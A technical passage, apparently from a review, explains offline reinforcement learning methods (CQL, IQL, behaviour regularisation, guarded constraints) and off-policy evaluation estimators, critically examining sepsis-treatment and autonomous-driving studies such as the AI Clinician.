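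$$\min_{Q}\; \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{Bellman}}(Q)$$

The last term is the ordinary training error, which measures how far each estimate is from the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimizing it mainly lowers the highest estimate. The term after it raises the estimates for the actions that people took. If the recorded action already has by far the highest estimate, these two terms nearly cancel.

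*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that the learned value is a lower bound on the policy's true value, provided the policy changes slowly during training. An underestimate is safer than an overestimate. The proof still assumes that the effects of each dose can be learned from the log, which may be false if doctors had unrecorded reasons for their choices.

A lower bound can also be so low that it is useless. According to *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), with no approximation error the gap between the learned and true values is the Pearson chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the behaviour policy. If the new policy always takes an action that doctors chose with probability $p$, this divergence is

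$$\frac{1}{p} - 1$$

Before it is scaled by the weight $\alpha$, the penalty equals 1 for an action that doctors chose half the time and 99 for one they chose 1% of the time. A high $\alpha$ keeps the policy close to what doctors usually do, even where they are usually wrong, and a low $\alpha$ allows values to be overestimated again.

The formula's penalty depends on the proportion of similar decisions in which an action was chosen, not on the number of recorded examples. An action chosen in 1% of 100,000 similar decisions has 1,000 examples, while one chosen in 1% of 500 has five. Both receive the same penalty, even though the log contains a lot of evidence about the first and almost none about the second.

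### Implicit Q-learning

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids the problem by never asking for the value of an unrecorded action while it learns values. It learns a separate state value $V(s)$ from the recorded actions and uses $r + \gamma V(s')$ as the target for $Q(s,a)$. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) fits $V$ by expectile regression, a form of averaging that treats errors above and below the estimate differently:

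$$\mathcal{L}_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,\left|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a) < V(s)\}\right|\,\left(Q(s,a) - V(s)\right)^2\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. At $\tau = 0.5$ the result is the ordinary average. A higher $\tau$ gives more weight to actions whose values are above the current estimate. Suppose doctors used three doses equally often in some state, with values of 0, 0 and 10. Then $V$ is 3.3 at $\tau = 0.5$, 5.4 at 0.7 and 8.2 at 0.9, and it approaches 10 as $\tau$ approaches 1. IQL can therefore get close to the value of the best recorded action without evaluating any unrecorded one.

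The policy then learns by weighted cloning, which copies each recorded action with the weight

$$e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))}$$

At $\beta = 1$, an action worth 2 more than $V(s)$ counts about 7.4 times as much as one worth exactly $V(s)$. As *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) explains, $\beta$ sets where the policy falls between a copy of the behaviour policy and a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated value.

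In theory, raising $\tau$ moves $V$ toward the best value that the recorded actions support, if the estimates are accurate. But IQL does not guarantee a lower bound, and raising $\tau$ also brings back the maximum's bias toward chance overestimates, now only among recorded actions. A rare dose whose few recipients all survived can therefore dominate the estimate. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), setting $\tau$ too high cut the total benchmark score by 16.2%. The trained policy, a neural network, also outputs an action in every state, including states unlike any in the log.

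### Behaviour regularisation

The simplest remedy adds a penalty for departing from the recorded action. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the general form:

$$\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[Q(s,\pi(s)) - \alpha\, F(\pi(s), a)\right]$$

Here $F$ measures how far the policy's action is from the recorded one. A high $\alpha$ produces a policy that nearly copies the recorded actions, while a low $\alpha$ lets the policy choose actions whose values are overestimated. In *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), adding a cloning term to the policy update of a standard algorithm was enough to match the best methods on a set of robot tasks, with less than half the computation.

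The penalty does not guarantee that the policy is safe, because a large enough overestimate outweighs it. The choice of $F$ can also lead to unsafe actions. If half the recorded drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the action with the smallest average squared distance from theirs is to drive straight into the obstacle. A policy that gives a probability for each manoeuvre avoids this, since it can make passing on either side more likely than driving straight ahead.

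*Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared several versions of this approach and found that different distance measures performed about equally well, and that good tuning mattered more than most other design choices. Tuning is difficult for a hospital because it requires comparing policies that nobody has run, and the paper describes such comparisons as an open problem.

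### Cloning and CQL on Waymo's data

Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) is an early large-scale example of combining imitation with rewards in driving, using more than 100,000 miles of urban driving data to train the policy. Imitation alone did well in easy situations that the data covered thoroughly, but adding rewards reduced failures in the most difficult situations by over 38%.

Guillen-Perez's later experiment on Waymo's public dataset, described above, compared cloning with CQL. He reports in the abstract that CQL had 3.2 times the success rate and a 7.4 times lower collision rate than the best clone across 1,000 unseen scenes. The percentages in his results table give 3.1 and 7.6, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

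The first attempts to improve cloning used better networks. The simplest network succeeded in 5.2% of scenes and collided in 45.8%. A transformer, which can represent how all the road users relate to each other, was the best clone, but the large gain came only from training the same transformer with CQL, using $\alpha = 10$.

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of CQL's pessimism from the effect of having a reward, because the results include no version with the reward but without the penalty. They also include no other offline algorithm. The improved policy is still far from safe. In a thousand nine-second scenes, or two and a half hours of driving, the car collided about 41 times. In at least another 41% of scenes, it avoided a collision but did not succeed.

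### How the mix of logged drivers changed the result

The pseudo-expert study by Noguchi and Yamamoto of Toyota does include a version without the penalty. Their policy sees only camera images and chooses among 4,096 standard paths. They produced the log by running flawed driving policies in a photorealistic simulator, so it contains many crashes that ordinary cloning would copy. Instead, they take a human driver's recorded paths at the two positions nearest to the car, interpolate between those paths, and train the policy to favour the standard path closest to the result. A weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of this preference relative to the estimated values.

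With $\alpha = 0$, the policy collided in 87.3% of dangerous scenes, such as a vehicle cutting in from the side, and completed only 21.6% of its route in ordinary traffic. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it collided in 29.9% of dangerous scenes and completed 52.8% of its route. Raising $\alpha$ to 1 brought collisions back up to 48.8%. With $\alpha = 0.2$, doubling the reward's penalty for a crash raised collisions in dangerous scenes from 28.1% to 37.2% and cut route completion from 46.5% to 34.5%.

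The choice of drivers in the log mattered just as much. The table compares results from different logs, using the same algorithm, reward and $\alpha$ of 0.2. VAD and VADv2 are driving models trained by imitation, and the noise is a random disturbance added to their planned paths.

| Policies that produced the log | Route completed, ordinary scenes | Collisions, dangerous scenes |
|---|---|---|
| VAD, mild noise | 40.7% | 45.0% |
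| VAD, strong noise | 70.9% | 69.4% |
| Random driving | 67.0% | 74.2% |
| VAD with mild noise, plus random driving | 72.0% | 74.7% |
| VAD with mild noise, plus VAD with strong noise | 46.5% | 28.1% |
| VADv2, mild noise | 56.5% | 83.1% |

Noguchi and Yamamoto offer a hypothesis to explain these results. In a log full of random swerves, driving straight ahead looks excellent by comparison, so the policy learns to keep going even when it should stop. A log from a more consistent but flawed driver would link ordinary manoeuvres to crashes, which would make the policy more careful. Because there were only 20 dangerous scenes, small differences in the table mean little, but the large ones are still a warning that retraining a policy after adding new data can make it drive further and crash more.

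No version performed well on every measure. The main version, with $\alpha = 0.1$, still collided in 51.1% of ordinary scenes. Replacing the pseudo-expert with ordinary cloning of the log reduced the collision rate in dangerous scenes to 17.9%, but the car completed only 16.0% of its route. This training method would also be hard to reproduce outside a simulator, because no hospital can deliberately add harmful treatment decisions to its log.

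### Restricting where the policy leads

A policy can choose a common dose at every step and still lead a patient into states that are rare in the log. For example, a moderate amount of fluid is common in any single four-hour step, but the log may contain hardly any patients who received that amount in all 18 steps. CQL only discourages unusual actions. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adds a constraint on the states those actions lead to.

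They train a classifier $\hat g$, the "guardian", which gives 1 when a pair of state and action lies outside the range of the log and 0 when it lies inside. The policy then maximizes its expected reward subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h} \gamma^{h}\, \hat g(s_h, a_h)\right] \le \bar c$$

where $h$ counts the steps and $\bar c$ is a small allowance. Lowering $\bar c$ keeps patients in familiar conditions but rules out more treatments. Two further constraints limit how often oxygen saturation falls below 92% and urine output below 0.5 ml per kilogram an hour. These apply during training and are separate from hard limits that check each dose at the bedside.

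The theory guarantees, with a chosen high probability, that the policy stays within the log's range for a set number of steps. However, the proof uses a type of classifier that is too slow for large datasets, so the experiments used an approximation. The algorithm also checks the constraint on predicted states, which are only as accurate as the model of how patients respond to treatment.

The experiment used data from 18,923 intensive care stays with sepsis and a model that predicted each patient's next state from similar recorded cases. Without the guardian, a policy trained in this model almost never matched the doctors' decisions and earned about a tenth of their average reward. With it, the policy matched their decisions 55% of the time, earned 51% more reward than they did, and had an estimated mortality of 1.38%, compared with 6.32% under standard care.

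The mortality figure is weak evidence of benefit, because the same kind of patient model both trained the policy and estimated its death rate. If the policy learned to exploit an error in the model, that error would also lower its estimated death rate. The evidence that the guardian keeps the policy close to the doctors' recorded decisions is stronger. Adding it to CQL raised agreement with doctors from 79% to 91%, but also raised estimated mortality from 4.86% to 5.53%. The guardian may have blocked some good treatments, or part of the benefit estimated without it may never have been real. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

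### Penalties that grow with distance from the data

Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, changes the reward instead. For each recorded pair of state and action, his method measures the average distance to the ten nearest pairs in the log. The 30% of pairs with the closest neighbours receive no penalty. For the others, the reward becomes

$$r_{\text{geo}}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda(s,a)\,U(s,a)$$

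where $U$ is the standardized distance beyond the 30% threshold and the weight $\lambda$ also rises with distance, from half its base value towards double. IQL then trains on the modified reward. The base value trades improvement against caution, but how much caution the policy gets now depends on the data nearby. He calls this *geometric pessimism*.

On one of three simulated robot tasks, the method raised IQL's average score from 80 to 99 and made the results far more consistent across training runs. On the other two it made little difference. On sepsis records, its choices matched the doctors' less often than plain IQL's did (64.2% against 68.7%), but more often in the last few steps of a stay (86.4% against 75.0%). Its own value function also rated the actions it chose slightly above the doctors' choices, whereas plain IQL's choices scored slightly below them.

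Wanjari interprets this as active policy improvement, but the evidence doesn't establish that. Overestimation would also make the value function assign high values to its own policy's choices, and he gives no independent estimate of patient outcomes. Agreement in the last steps isn't evidence of benefit either, since some of those patients were dying.

He also proves that a penalty proportional to distance gives a lower bound on the true value. The proof assumes that the estimates are already accurate on the recorded data and that similar patients given similar doses have similar outcomes. The second assumption may fail near the dose at which a drug becomes toxic. The penalty he uses in training also differs from the one in the proof, because it is zero for the closest 30% of pairs and applies only to recorded pairs.

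### Staying close to the log or leaving it

All these methods involve the same trade-off. A policy held close to the log repeats the mistakes recorded there, such as leaving treatment unchanged despite high blood sugar in the Singapore diabetes log. If the policy departs from the log, the developers lack the records they need to check whether its choices are better. More careful tuning doesn't remove this trade-off, because a single weight holds the policy equally close to the log whether a patient has thousands of comparable cases or five.

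A good reply is to let the caution depend on how much data each state and action has. A simple version subtracts a margin from each estimate $\hat Q$ and chooses the action with the highest remaining score:

$$\hat Q(s,a) - \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

Here $n(s,a)$ is the number of different patients and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their outcomes, about 75 on the AI Clinician's scale. Suppose 410 of 500 patients survived on the usual dose. The dose's estimate is 64, and subtracting the margin gives a score of about 57. If all five patients on a rare dose survived, that dose has an estimate of 100 but a score of only 33, so the policy keeps the usual dose. Among another type of patient, 350 of 400 survived on an alternative dose. Its estimate is 75 and its score is about 67, higher than the usual dose's, so the policy departs from common practice for these patients.

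PROP-RL, the diuretic pipeline, similarly departs from most doctors' usual choice only where the log has plenty of examples of both that choice and the alternative. This seems the most defensible use of offline reinforcement learning in medicine. The support audit shows where such departures are possible before anyone trains a policy.

A margin based on $n$ covers only chance error. If doctors gave the alternative dose to patients who looked healthier in ways nobody recorded, 400 cases will mislead almost as badly as 40,000. Distances have a similar weakness, since two patients can match on all 13 measurements in Yan and colleagues' model but differ in a factor it omits that determines whether a drug harms them.

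Adaptive caution also helps only where doctors or drivers disagree. When all of them make the same mistake, the log has thousands of examples of it and none of the better action, so a cautious policy will repeat the mistake. Finding the better action then requires a trial or knowledge from outside the log.

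## Estimating the policy's value from the log

Before agreeing to a trial of a new policy, people will want an estimate of how well it would perform, but the only available data come from doctors or drivers who often chose differently. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates a target policy's value from data that a different policy produced. Some estimators give extra weight to records that match the target policy, some use a model to predict the missing outcomes, and some do both.

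They all assume that the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

### Reweighting recorded patients

*Importance sampling* gives each patient a weight. The weight measures how much likelier the target policy was than the doctors to choose the treatments that the patient actually received:

$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

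Here $\pi_e$ is the target policy, $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy and $T$ is the number of decisions. A patient with a weight of 4 stands in for four patients. If $G_i$ is the discounted sum of patient $i$'s rewards and $n$ is the number of patients, two common estimates of the policy's value are

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} w_i G_i \qquad\qquad \hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

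The left-hand formula is ordinary importance sampling. Weighted importance sampling, on the right, divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients.

The table shows six invented patients with two decisions each. The reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, without discounting. Doctors chose patient A's first treatment for 50% of similar patients, and the target policy would choose it 90% of the time, so the first ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

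| Patient | Ratio, first decision | Ratio, second decision | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 3.0 | 5.40 | survived |
| B | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.50 | survived |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | died |
| D | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.30 | survived |
| E | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | died |
| F | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.36 | survived |

Ordinary importance sampling gives 108.7, which is impossible on a scale that stops at 100. The weighted version gives 75.8. But patient A carries 63% of the total weight, and if she had died, the weighted estimate would have been −49.8. The effective sample size makes this fragility visible:

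$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{8.6^2}{32.6} \approx 2.3$$

So the six patients carry about as much information as 2.3 equally weighted ones.

Ordinary importance sampling is unbiased, meaning that its errors would cancel out over many logs, provided that the doctors' probabilities are known exactly and the doctors sometimes choose every treatment that the target policy might choose. The estimate from a single log can still be far off. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) split a set of sepsis records at random 50 times, and ordinary importance sampling gave estimates outside the possible range by many orders of magnitude. Weighted importance sampling is biased in small samples, but its estimates always stay within the range of observed outcomes, so it is usually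 the better choice for one hospital's log.

A step-by-step variant weights each reward only by the decisions that came before it. This helps with a disease like diabetes, where each visit can have its own reward, but not with sepsis if the only reward is for survival at the end.

### How quickly matching records run out

Many learned policies always choose the same treatment in a given state. A patient then has a weight of zero unless every recorded treatment matches the policy's choice. If doctors take the policy's action half the time, independently at each step, an 18-step record has a one in $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ chance of matching throughout. The AI Clinician's test set held 79,073 admissions, so if they all had 18 steps, we would expect 0.3 matches. At 90% agreement, about 15% of records would match. Importance sampling therefore gives a useful estimate only for policies that stay close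 to what the doctors did.

Real logs give similar results. Gottesman and colleagues found that, on average, only 25 of 3,855 test patients had a non-zero weight under their learned policy. They call this count the effective sample size, though the formula above would give a lower number unless all 25 weights were equal. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action left only 167 patients with a non-zero weight.

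The 25 remaining patients also had unusually short records, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps against 13 for the whole group, because a shorter record contains fewer treatment decisions that could differ from the policy's. The same selection effect led one weighted estimator to rank a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors above every alternative. Its estimate used only patients who had received neither, and those patients were less ill to begin with.

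One remedy is to let the target policy spread its probability over several reasonable treatments, which gives more patients a non-zero weight. Gottesman and colleagues add that a doctor might prefer to see several options anyway. But the estimate then applies only to this policy, not to software that always displays the top treatment.

Another remedy, *marginalised importance weighting*, avoids the long product. It weights each pair of state and treatment by how often the target policy would reach it relative to the doctors, regardless of the earlier steps. This ratio has to be learned from the log, and the learned ratio can be wrong. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a step to correct it. This cut the average error in the estimated value from 2.99 to 0.710 on D4RL, a set of benchmark tasks, and from 0.176 to 0.110 on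 a simulated pole-balancing task. The gains are encouraging, but a hospital has no true value to compare its estimate with.

### Getting the doctors' probabilities wrong

Hospitals don't know $\pi_b$, so developers fit a model to predict the doctors' choices and divide by the probabilities it predicts. Small errors in these probabilities multiply across steps, so if the model understates the probability of each recorded treatment by 10%, the weight of an 18-step record is about 6.7 times too large. Weighted importance sampling cancels an error that inflates every patient's weight equally, but these errors tend to vary with the severity of illness and the length of stay.

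In *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) found that an average error of only 0.06 in the estimated action probabilities could shift the estimated value by more than 50% in a simulated navigation task.

They then compared models of doctors' treatment choices in sepsis. A neural network put about 21% of its probability on the wrong treatments for the mildest cases and about 43% for the sickest. A model that averages over the most similar recorded patients did better, at 13% and 20%. The comparison somewhat favours the second model, because the reference probabilities also came from averaging over similar patients.

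Their next test avoids this problem, and other developers could copy it. They divided the patients into two groups and treated the doctors' behaviour in the first group as the target policy. They then estimated its value from the second group's records and compared this estimate with the first group's actual outcomes. With weighted importance sampling and a random split, the mean squared error was 2.48 for the similar-patients model and 4.04 for the neural network. When the groups differed in their use of vasopressors, the errors were 2.04 and 4.65.

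*Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2018) found that estimating the behaviour policy's probabilities from the same data used for the evaluation often reduced the error, even compared with using the true probabilities. Suppose drivers choose a manoeuvre half the time in the long run, but 60 times out of 100 in this log. Dividing by the observed 0.6 instead of the true 0.5 corrects for the surplus. Estimation can therefore help a robotaxi fleet that has recorded its exact probabilities, but it doesn't solve the problem for a hospital whose model predicts doctors' choices badly.

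Comparing the doctors' estimated death rate with the real one, as PROP-RL does, is a good minimum check. Lee and colleagues point out that a mismatch can arise because the states lose information that doctors used, or because doctors changed their practice between the two sets of records.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) does without the doctors' probabilities. It learns a value function $Q$ for the target policy by repeatedly fitting $Q(s,a)$ to

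$$r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi_e(a' \mid s')\, Q(s',a')$$

The policy's estimated value is the average of $\sum_a \pi_e(a \mid s_0)\,Q(s_0,a)$ over the patients' first recorded states. Every recorded step contributes, including steps from patients whose later treatment departed from the policy, so the estimate doesn't depend on only a few patients when records are long.

Unlike Q-learning, FQE does not take a maximum over actions. But the policy may already have selected doses whose estimated values were high by chance, and FQE will overestimate those values again if it uses data from the same patients. Developers should therefore train the policy on one group of patients and evaluate it on another.

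Using separate patients does not fix missing support. The estimate can look steady even where no doctor gave the policy's dose, because the same fitted model gives much the same prediction every time. FQE greatly overestimated policy value in the insulin simulations described earlier, and direct value estimates on a stroke registry were 5 to 131 times too high. FQE is most useful when records are long, rewards are frequent, and the support audit finds plenty of examples of the policy's choices.

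### Doubly robust estimation

A doubly robust estimator starts with a fitted model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct it:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\hat V(s_{i,0}) + \sum_t \gamma^t w_{i,t}\left(r_{i,t} + \gamma \hat V(s_{i,t+1}) - \hat Q(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\right)\right]$$

The weight $w_{i,t}$ is the product of the ratios up to and including step $t$. The expression in the inner brackets is how much better or worse a recorded step turned out than the model predicted.

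For example, in a case with one decision, the model estimates the value of the policy's dose at 80. Doctors gave that dose to 100 of 200 similar patients, so those 100 have a weight of 2 each and the other 100 have a weight of 0. The patients who received the dose had an average outcome of 70, which is 10 below the model's estimate. The correction is therefore $(100 \times 2 \times -10)/200 = -10$, and the estimate falls to 70.

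The method is called doubly robust because the correction averages zero if the model is right, even when the weights are wrong, and removes the model's error if the weights are right. It is a good choice when the developers are moderately confident in both the model and the weights and the effective sample size is reasonably large.

When the weights are poor, the correction can make the estimate worse. In the random split by Raghu and colleagues, a fitted model alone had a mean squared error of 0.177, while the doubly robust estimates built on it had an error of about 2. When the two groups differed in vasopressor use, the model's error was 3.87 and the doubly robust error was 3.90, so the correction didn't help either. Each estimate used only 200 patients, and the correction might have done better with a larger sample.

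### Model-based estimation

Developers can also fit a model $\hat P(s' \mid s,a)$ of how patients respond and run the policy in it. They start with a recorded patient, let the policy choose a dose, draw the next state from the model, and repeat until the end of the stay. The estimated value is the average return over thousands of runs. A doctor can inspect each simulated course of illness, which no other estimator allows. The method is most credible where physiology constrains the model, as with insulin and glucose.

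Its errors build up from step to step, and a policy trained on the same model will tend to exploit them. The sepsis experiments by Gottesman and colleagues offer a simple way to notice this. They used a discount factor of 0.95, an average stay of 13 steps and rewards of ±100 at the end. With 21% of patients dying, the doctors' value should be about

$$0.95^{13} \times (79 - 21) \approx 30$$

If nobody died and the length of stays didn't change, the value would be about 51. The model-based estimate for the learned policy was around 70, which would require no deaths and stays of about seven steps. Converting an estimate into deaths and lengths of stay takes a minute and can expose an absurd result.

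The learned policy looked better than the doctors under a weighted doubly robust estimator, which uses a model as well as importance weights, but not under weighted importance sampling alone.

### An estimate that depends on two patients

Recent studies often report results from several estimators. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) uses four: a learned patient model, FQE, weighted importance sampling and a weighted doubly robust estimator. It also mixes 5% of uniformly random behaviour into its estimate of the doctors' policy. With 25 possible treatments, that would keep every treatment's probability at 0.2% or higher and limit the size of the importance ratios. Such details can change the estimated value, but abstracts leave them out.

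In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) show how closely two estimators can agree even when the evidence is limited. They trained a language model to copy doctors' choices among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. At each step, the system samples eight proposals from the language model, and a separate value model picks one, favoring those on which its two internal estimates roughly agree.

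Free-text advice from a language model has no readily usable probability for each dose, so nobody could compute its importance weights. Here the team can. If $F(a)$ is the total probability of the treatments ranked no higher than $a$, and $F^-(a)$ is the same total without $a$, the chance that the system chooses $a$ from $N$ proposals is

$$F(a)^N - F^-(a)^N$$

For example, if the top-ranked treatment has a 20% chance of appearing in each proposal, the system will choose it with probability $1 - 0.8^8$, or about 83%.

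The team evaluated the system on 500 patients. Rewards are +1 for survival and −1 for death, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, so every true value lies between −1 and 1.

| Policy | Doubly robust value | FQE value | Effective sample size (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors (estimated) | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 |
| Small network that copies doctors | −0.481 | 0.583 | 2.5 |
| Random doses | −1.498 | 0.395 | 1.0 |
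| Value model alone, with randomised choices | 1.136 | 0.617 | 2.7 |
| Language model with selection | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 |

The selected policy beat the doctors by 0.214 on the doubly robust estimate, with a 95% interval of 0.091 to 0.300. FQE also favours the policy. But two of the doubly robust values in the table are impossible, and a network trained to copy the doctors scored far below the doctors themselves. Under the selected policy, one patient accounts for two thirds of the total weight. The team capped individual ratios at 20, and 47% of the policy's ratios hit the upper or lower limit.

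The two estimates differ more than they appear to. The test patients had about ten steps each, so the average value would be roughly 0.92 if nobody died. The doubly robust value of 0.881 implies a death rate of about 2%, and the FQE value implies about 13%, while 15.2% of these patients actually died. The estimates also aren't independent, because the doubly robust estimator starts from FQE's predictions. Pei and colleagues acknowledge most of this and warn against reading the values as treatment effects or changes in mortality.

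At a second hospital, with 571 patients, the team blended every policy with the doctors' behaviour until the ratios stayed between 1/20 and 20 and the effective sample size passed a minimum. The doubly robust gain was then 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. This smaller gain doesn't refute the first result, because the second analysis considered only vasopressors and blending brings a policy closer to the doctors' behaviour by design, but it gives a better idea of what the data can support.

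### A lower bound on the value

The decision to start a trial should depend on a cautious estimate as well as the most likely one. The usual way to get one is the bootstrap. The developer draws $n$ patients from the log with replacement, recomputes the estimate and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The value that 95% of the results exceed is a 95% lower confidence bound. The developer draws whole patients rather than single steps because successive steps of one patient are not independent.

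A rough calculation shows how the bound depends on the effective sample size:

$$\hat V - 1.645\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

Suppose a policy has an estimated value of 75 on the AI Clinician's scale, which, without discounting, corresponds to 12.5% of patients dying. The standard deviation $\sigma$ of the outcomes is then about 66. With an effective sample size of 400, the lower bound on the policy's value is about 70, well above the 56.9 estimated for the doctors. With an effective sample size of 25, the lower bound falls to about 53, so the policy might be worse than the doctors.

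Both methods are unreliable when a few patients carry most of the weight. If three patients have nearly all the weight and all three survived, almost every resample will give an estimate of near-perfect survival. Pei and colleagues also kept their fitted models fixed while resampling, so their intervals leave out the uncertainty from training those models. Refitting every model in each resample takes more computation but gives an interval that better reflects this uncertainty.

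Bounds that assume nothing about the shape of the distribution have to allow for the largest possible weight. Hoeffding's inequality is a standard bound of this kind. For 79,073 patients with 18-step records and 50% agreement, it would subtract more than 200,000 points from an estimate on a scale of −100 to 100.

### Harm that the average hides

A policy can be dangerous for some patients even when its value is known exactly. Suppose mortality is 15%, and a policy lowers it to 12% in 95% of patients but raises it to 45% in the remaining 5%, who have weak hearts. Overall mortality falls to 13.65%, so the policy's value rises even though mortality triples among patients with weak hearts.

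The log may contain too little data to show whether the policy harms a small group of patients. If 5% of patients have weak hearts, an overall effective sample size of 100 includes the equivalent of about five of them. Even if all five survived, a death rate of 45% in that group would remain plausible. A confidence bound on the average value doesn't help, because it describes uncertainty about the average and not the spread between patients. Developers need separate estimates for each group that clinicians consider vulnerable, and for each serious harm, such as kidney injury. Where the effective sample size is too small for these estimates, the policy should defer to the doctor.

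Pei and colleagues split their patients into five groups by predicted risk, and the policy's estimated value was higher than the doctors' in each. They made these estimates only with FQE, so the result depends on the model's extrapolations being correct in every group.

Agreement with doctors can also hide harm, because a policy that copies a bad habit scores well for it. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) adds counterfactual clinical audits to look for this. For its standard results, though, it trains each model from five random starting points and reports only the run closest to the recorded doses, so readers can't see how much the value varied between runs.

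### Choosing among candidate policies

Developers usually evaluate more than one policy. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, a study of ventilator settings in intensive care, generated 500 candidate policies from different random splits of the data. It estimated each policy's value using weighted importance sampling with a bootstrap, then kept the policy with the highest 95% lower bound.

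Choosing the policy with the highest 95% lower bound is better than choosing the one with the highest estimate, but it still favors policies whose values were overestimated by chance. If 500 candidates were equally good, about 25 would have a lower bound above their true value, and this rule would pick one of them. The chosen policy therefore needs a new evaluation on patients whose data were not used to select it.

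Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared estimators by how well they ranked candidate policies for treating sepsis. FQE ranked them best but took the most computation, because it fits a new value function for each candidate. They therefore suggest shortening the list with an estimator that needs less computation, then ranking the remaining candidates with FQE. Ranking policies is easier than measuring their value, since an estimator that overrates every policy by 20 points still puts them in the right order. Their result therefore supports using FQE to choose a candidate but doesn't show that its value estimates are accurate.

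FQE and patient models also need tuning. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes choosing those settings as even less studied than choosing the policy. If a developer can try several versions of FQE and report one, a favourable result is weak evidence unless the developer chose the version beforehand.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) give the broadest warning in *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment*. They ran more than 17,000 evaluations on a public sepsis dataset, varying the estimator, the reward and other parts of the problem's definition. The algorithms' performance changed considerably with these choices, and in some cases a random policy scored higher than the learned ones. This means that some combinations of estimator and reward can't be used to distinguish a plausible treatment from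 a senseless one, not that random dosing is good for patients. Readers can only discover this problem if the study includes a random baseline, and Luo and colleagues found that many studies leave out such simple comparisons.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling for the AI Clinician, so all the concerns about matching records apply to it. Gottesman's figure of 25 patients comes from a different learned policy, but that experiment used the same Boston database and the same numbers of patient types and dose combinations, so the AI Clinician probably had the same problem. Its much larger test set would have helped. If the same 0.65% of patients had matched, about 500 of the 79,073 admissions would have counted, though these would probably have been the ones with the shortest stays.

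A more damaging criticism is that even a random policy can reproduce the finding that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between given and recommended doses for their own policy, for one that picks doses at random, and for one that never treats anybody. All three curves were U-shaped, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable.

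This happens because most doses are small and a few are very large, which puts three of the four non-zero dose levels close to zero on the plot. The gap between the recommended dose and the dose given is then nearly the same as the dose given. Sicker patients get larger doses, so the curve mostly shows that sicker patients die more often.

Grouping patients is another weak point. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups and reran the same clustering from different random starts, the resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatments. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. They also noticed that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment more highly.

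Luo and colleagues largely reproduced the AI Clinician's data preparation, with several changes. They excluded fluid given in the current four hours from the state because it is part of the action. They also excluded patients with gaps in the middle of their records, since the original version treated the steps on either side of a gap as consecutive. Jeter and colleagues, whom they cite among the critics, had examined the AI Clinician's recommendations for individual patients in 2019 instead of relying on averages.

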